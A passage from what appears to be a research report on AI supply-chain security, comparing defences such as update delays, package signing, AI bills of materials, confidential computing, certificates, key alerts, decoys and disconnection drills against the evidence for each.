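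Waiting before each update reduces that risk. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which thieves used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. Half of the releases were online for 3.1 hours or less. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. A one-day wait would also have avoided the two malicious versions of LiteLLM from March and the one from October.

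This is the best evidence for any of these controls, but it comes from replaying past attacks. If most companies waited a day before installing new releases, attackers could write code that stayed inactive for the first two days. Someone also has to discover the malicious release during the wait. Security firms can examine packages without using them in their own software, but the March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed a user's machine. Companies that wait also delay urgent fixes by a day unless they make exceptions.

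Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule in pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. The rule refuses a release if its publishing records are weaker than those of an earlier release, because a thief with a stolen password often skips the project's usual process. It would have stopped 17 of the 41 releases, but the attackers had enough access that they could have added the missing records and got 15 of those 17 past it. The rule also blocked legitimate software, stopping 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

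### What a signature proves

A signature on a package shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since. An attestation adds a signed record of the source code and build system that produced it. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that these guarantees are most useful when files pass through other companies' copies, where the original catalogue's protections no longer apply. The paper bases this on how distribution works, not on measurements. Google and Microsoft distribute models from Hugging Face in this way. If an author had signed a model, a stranger who took over the author's account name could not have produced a matching signature without the author's key.

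In the TanStack attack, the malicious packages had valid attestations, which are records of how a package was built. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for these records, explains that the attacker's code ran inside TanStack's real release process. The records listed the right repository and build system, but the code that ran there was not what TanStack intended. SLSA says the packages reached only its Build Level 2, not Level 3 as some reports said. Level 2 requires a hosted build system and authentic records. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another or reach the signing credentials.

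SLSA argues that a Level 3 system would have stopped this attack. That is plausible because the attacker relied on files shared between two builds, but nobody has rerun the attack to check. SLSA also notes that both runs that published malicious packages failed. An alert for any failed run that published something could have revealed the attack within minutes.

An independent rebuild is a stronger test, because a clean copy built elsewhere would not match a package altered during its release. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild packages from four public catalogues. Completed rebuilds matched the published package in 53% to 87% of cases, depending on the catalogue. The most common obstacle was finding the exact source code. The study excluded packages with no link to a public code repository, so the share of all packages that anyone could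 verify is lower. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in the four catalogues had attestations.

Rebuilding doesn't work for large models because their weights differ each time they are trained. A signature on a model file is still useful, but only if someone checks it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that developers check signatures.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For an AI bill of materials, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each data source's version, origin, fingerprint and contents, along with any changes made to the data before training. It also advises developers to sign the copies of a model saved during training and to check them before training resumes.

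Such a list shortens the search after an attack but doesn't block the attack itself. A software firm that had never knowingly installed LiteLLM could use the list to find it inside an AI agent framework. A model's list could name the model it was fine-tuned from, so that a warning about the original would reach the owners of models derived from it.

The supplier writes the list itself, and may leave out data it would rather not disclose or forget to update the list after a change. Lists of software also usually omit the vendors that hold a company's keys, so Uber would not have learned from one what Fireworks could reach. The coalition's recommendations include no measurement of how much faster companies with such lists respond.

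### Machines that belong to someone else

Wiz recommends separating customers with virtual machines, not containers alone, based on its tests of AI hosts. The tests show that containers can fail, but not how often virtual machines would. Neither containers nor virtual machines protect customers from the host itself, because whoever controls the machine can normally read its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot read. Some of Nvidia's AI chips extend the protection to the calculations they perform.

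A developer that wants a cloud host to run its model without being able to copy the weights can send them encrypted and keep the key. When the protected machine starts, the processor measures the software loaded on the machine and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, a process called attestation. The developer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the software it expected, and only then releases the key to the weights.

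The attestation report shows that a genuine chip, with its protections switched on, started the expected software. A bug in that software could still leak the weights, and anyone with a stolen API key could still use the model. If a host's own staff can approve new versions of the software, the developer also has to check each version or trust the staff.

Several companies had announced services of this kind by the end of 2025. Microsoft and Google rent out confidential virtual machines with Nvidia chips. Google also uses Nvidia's confidential computing to offer Gemini on customers' own premises, which is close to the case of a developer protecting its weights on someone else's machine. Tinfoil, a small inference provider, uses the technology to protect customers' prompts, since the weights of the models it runs are already published. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute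 and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp also protect users' requests, though not all use the same chips or methods. A company's promise to protect prompts is little evidence that it secures weights, and vice versa.

In October 2025, university researchers published physical attacks on these protections. Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, to defeat Intel's and AMD's protections on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail worked on newer memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an unprotected computer could pass as a protected one. The paper showed that extracting the keys also undermined the protection of Nvidia's chips.

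Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. That limit is reasonable if the threat is an intruder who breaks in over the internet, or another customer on the same host. But the host's own staff can open the machine. Confidential computing makes attacks by staff much harder, but a developer worried about them still needs guards, locked racks and a contract. If signing keys leak, the developer also needs a way to confirm that a report came from a machine in the agreed data centre.

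### Certificates

Customers often ask vendors for a security certificate or audit report. The two most common are an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how a company manages security, and a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls. The vendor chooses which systems each one covers. Neither document measures what the vendor could reach in a customer's systems. Two gateways could hold the same certificate even if one stored 200 customer keys and the other stored none.

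Defenders of certificates reply that they were never meant to measure how far a breach would spread. Thousands of customers can't each send an auditor, but one outside auditor can check for all of them whether a vendor removes former employees' accounts, tests its backups and follows its own rules. A small integrator would probably get no other independent evidence about a vendor. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, a certificate may indicate a lower p, the chance that a breach starts at the vendor, but it doesn't limit how far that breach spreads. None of the incident reports or studies here compares breach rates at certified and uncertified AI vendors, so they don't show whether certified vendors have a lower p.

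### Alerts

Alerts like Uber's treat anyone with a valid key as safe. Auth0, which sells login systems, points out that thieves often use stolen keys in ways that resemble normal work. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

Defenders reply that alerts should compare each key's activity with its usual pattern. A key normally used for English requests during office hours would stand out if it were used for thousands of requests at night in several languages. This works better for a small, steady service than for an organisation like METR, whose normal spending varies widely. A sensitive alert also produces false alarms, and staff who see too many may start to ignore them.

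Decoy keys avoid much of this problem. No legitimate program uses a decoy, so any attempt to use one is suspicious. Liu and colleagues' test of gateways is evidence that thieves do try to use them. But the customer gets no warning from a decoy left with a vendor if the thief copies only files, or recognises the decoy and doesn't use it.

### Knowing what to cut, and practising it

After an alert, a company has to know which keys to cancel. GitGuardian found that nearly half of the machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack held more than ten secrets each, and that 59% of the machines were shared build systems rather than programmers' own computers. It also found that about 28% of leaks occurred only outside code, in places such as chat and project-planning tools, so a search of the code would miss them.

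An inventory organised by vendor is easier to act on than a list of keys. The software firm behind the claims assistant might keep an inventory like this.

| Vendor | What it holds | How to cut it off | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Keys to three model services, 90 days of prompts | Cancel the keys at all three services | The claims assistant |
| Inference provider | A key to stored claims files, a fine-tuned model | Cancel the storage key, then request deletion | Overnight sorting of claims |
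| Meeting-notes app | A token for the shared drive | Revoke the token | Automatic notes |

The entries in the last column are often guesses until somebody tests them. In a disconnection drill, the firm cuts off one vendor at a planned time and records how long each step takes and what fails. It may discover that only one employee can cancel a key, or that an old program still uses the key. Fear of outages keeps many teams from replacing keys, so finding these problems in a drill could also help them act faster in an emergency.

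The right order of response steps can depend on whose systems were breached. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the TanStack malware caused further harm when victims revoked their tokens. A firm with an infected machine should therefore isolate it from the network before revoking the keys stored on it. If a key is stolen from a vendor's systems, the customer should revoke it immediately, because the customer can't isolate the vendor's machine and the key works until it is revoked.

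The evidence for cutting off access quickly comes from individual incidents. Help Net Security reports that a resale service supplied with stolen keys announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. There is no comparable evidence for drills, which are recommended for the same reason as fire drills, that practice prepares people for a real emergency.

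A drill also tests the replacement. If the firm switches to a second gateway, the company running that gateway needs its own keys and will see the same claims, so the firm should get the insurer's approval for that company before the drill.
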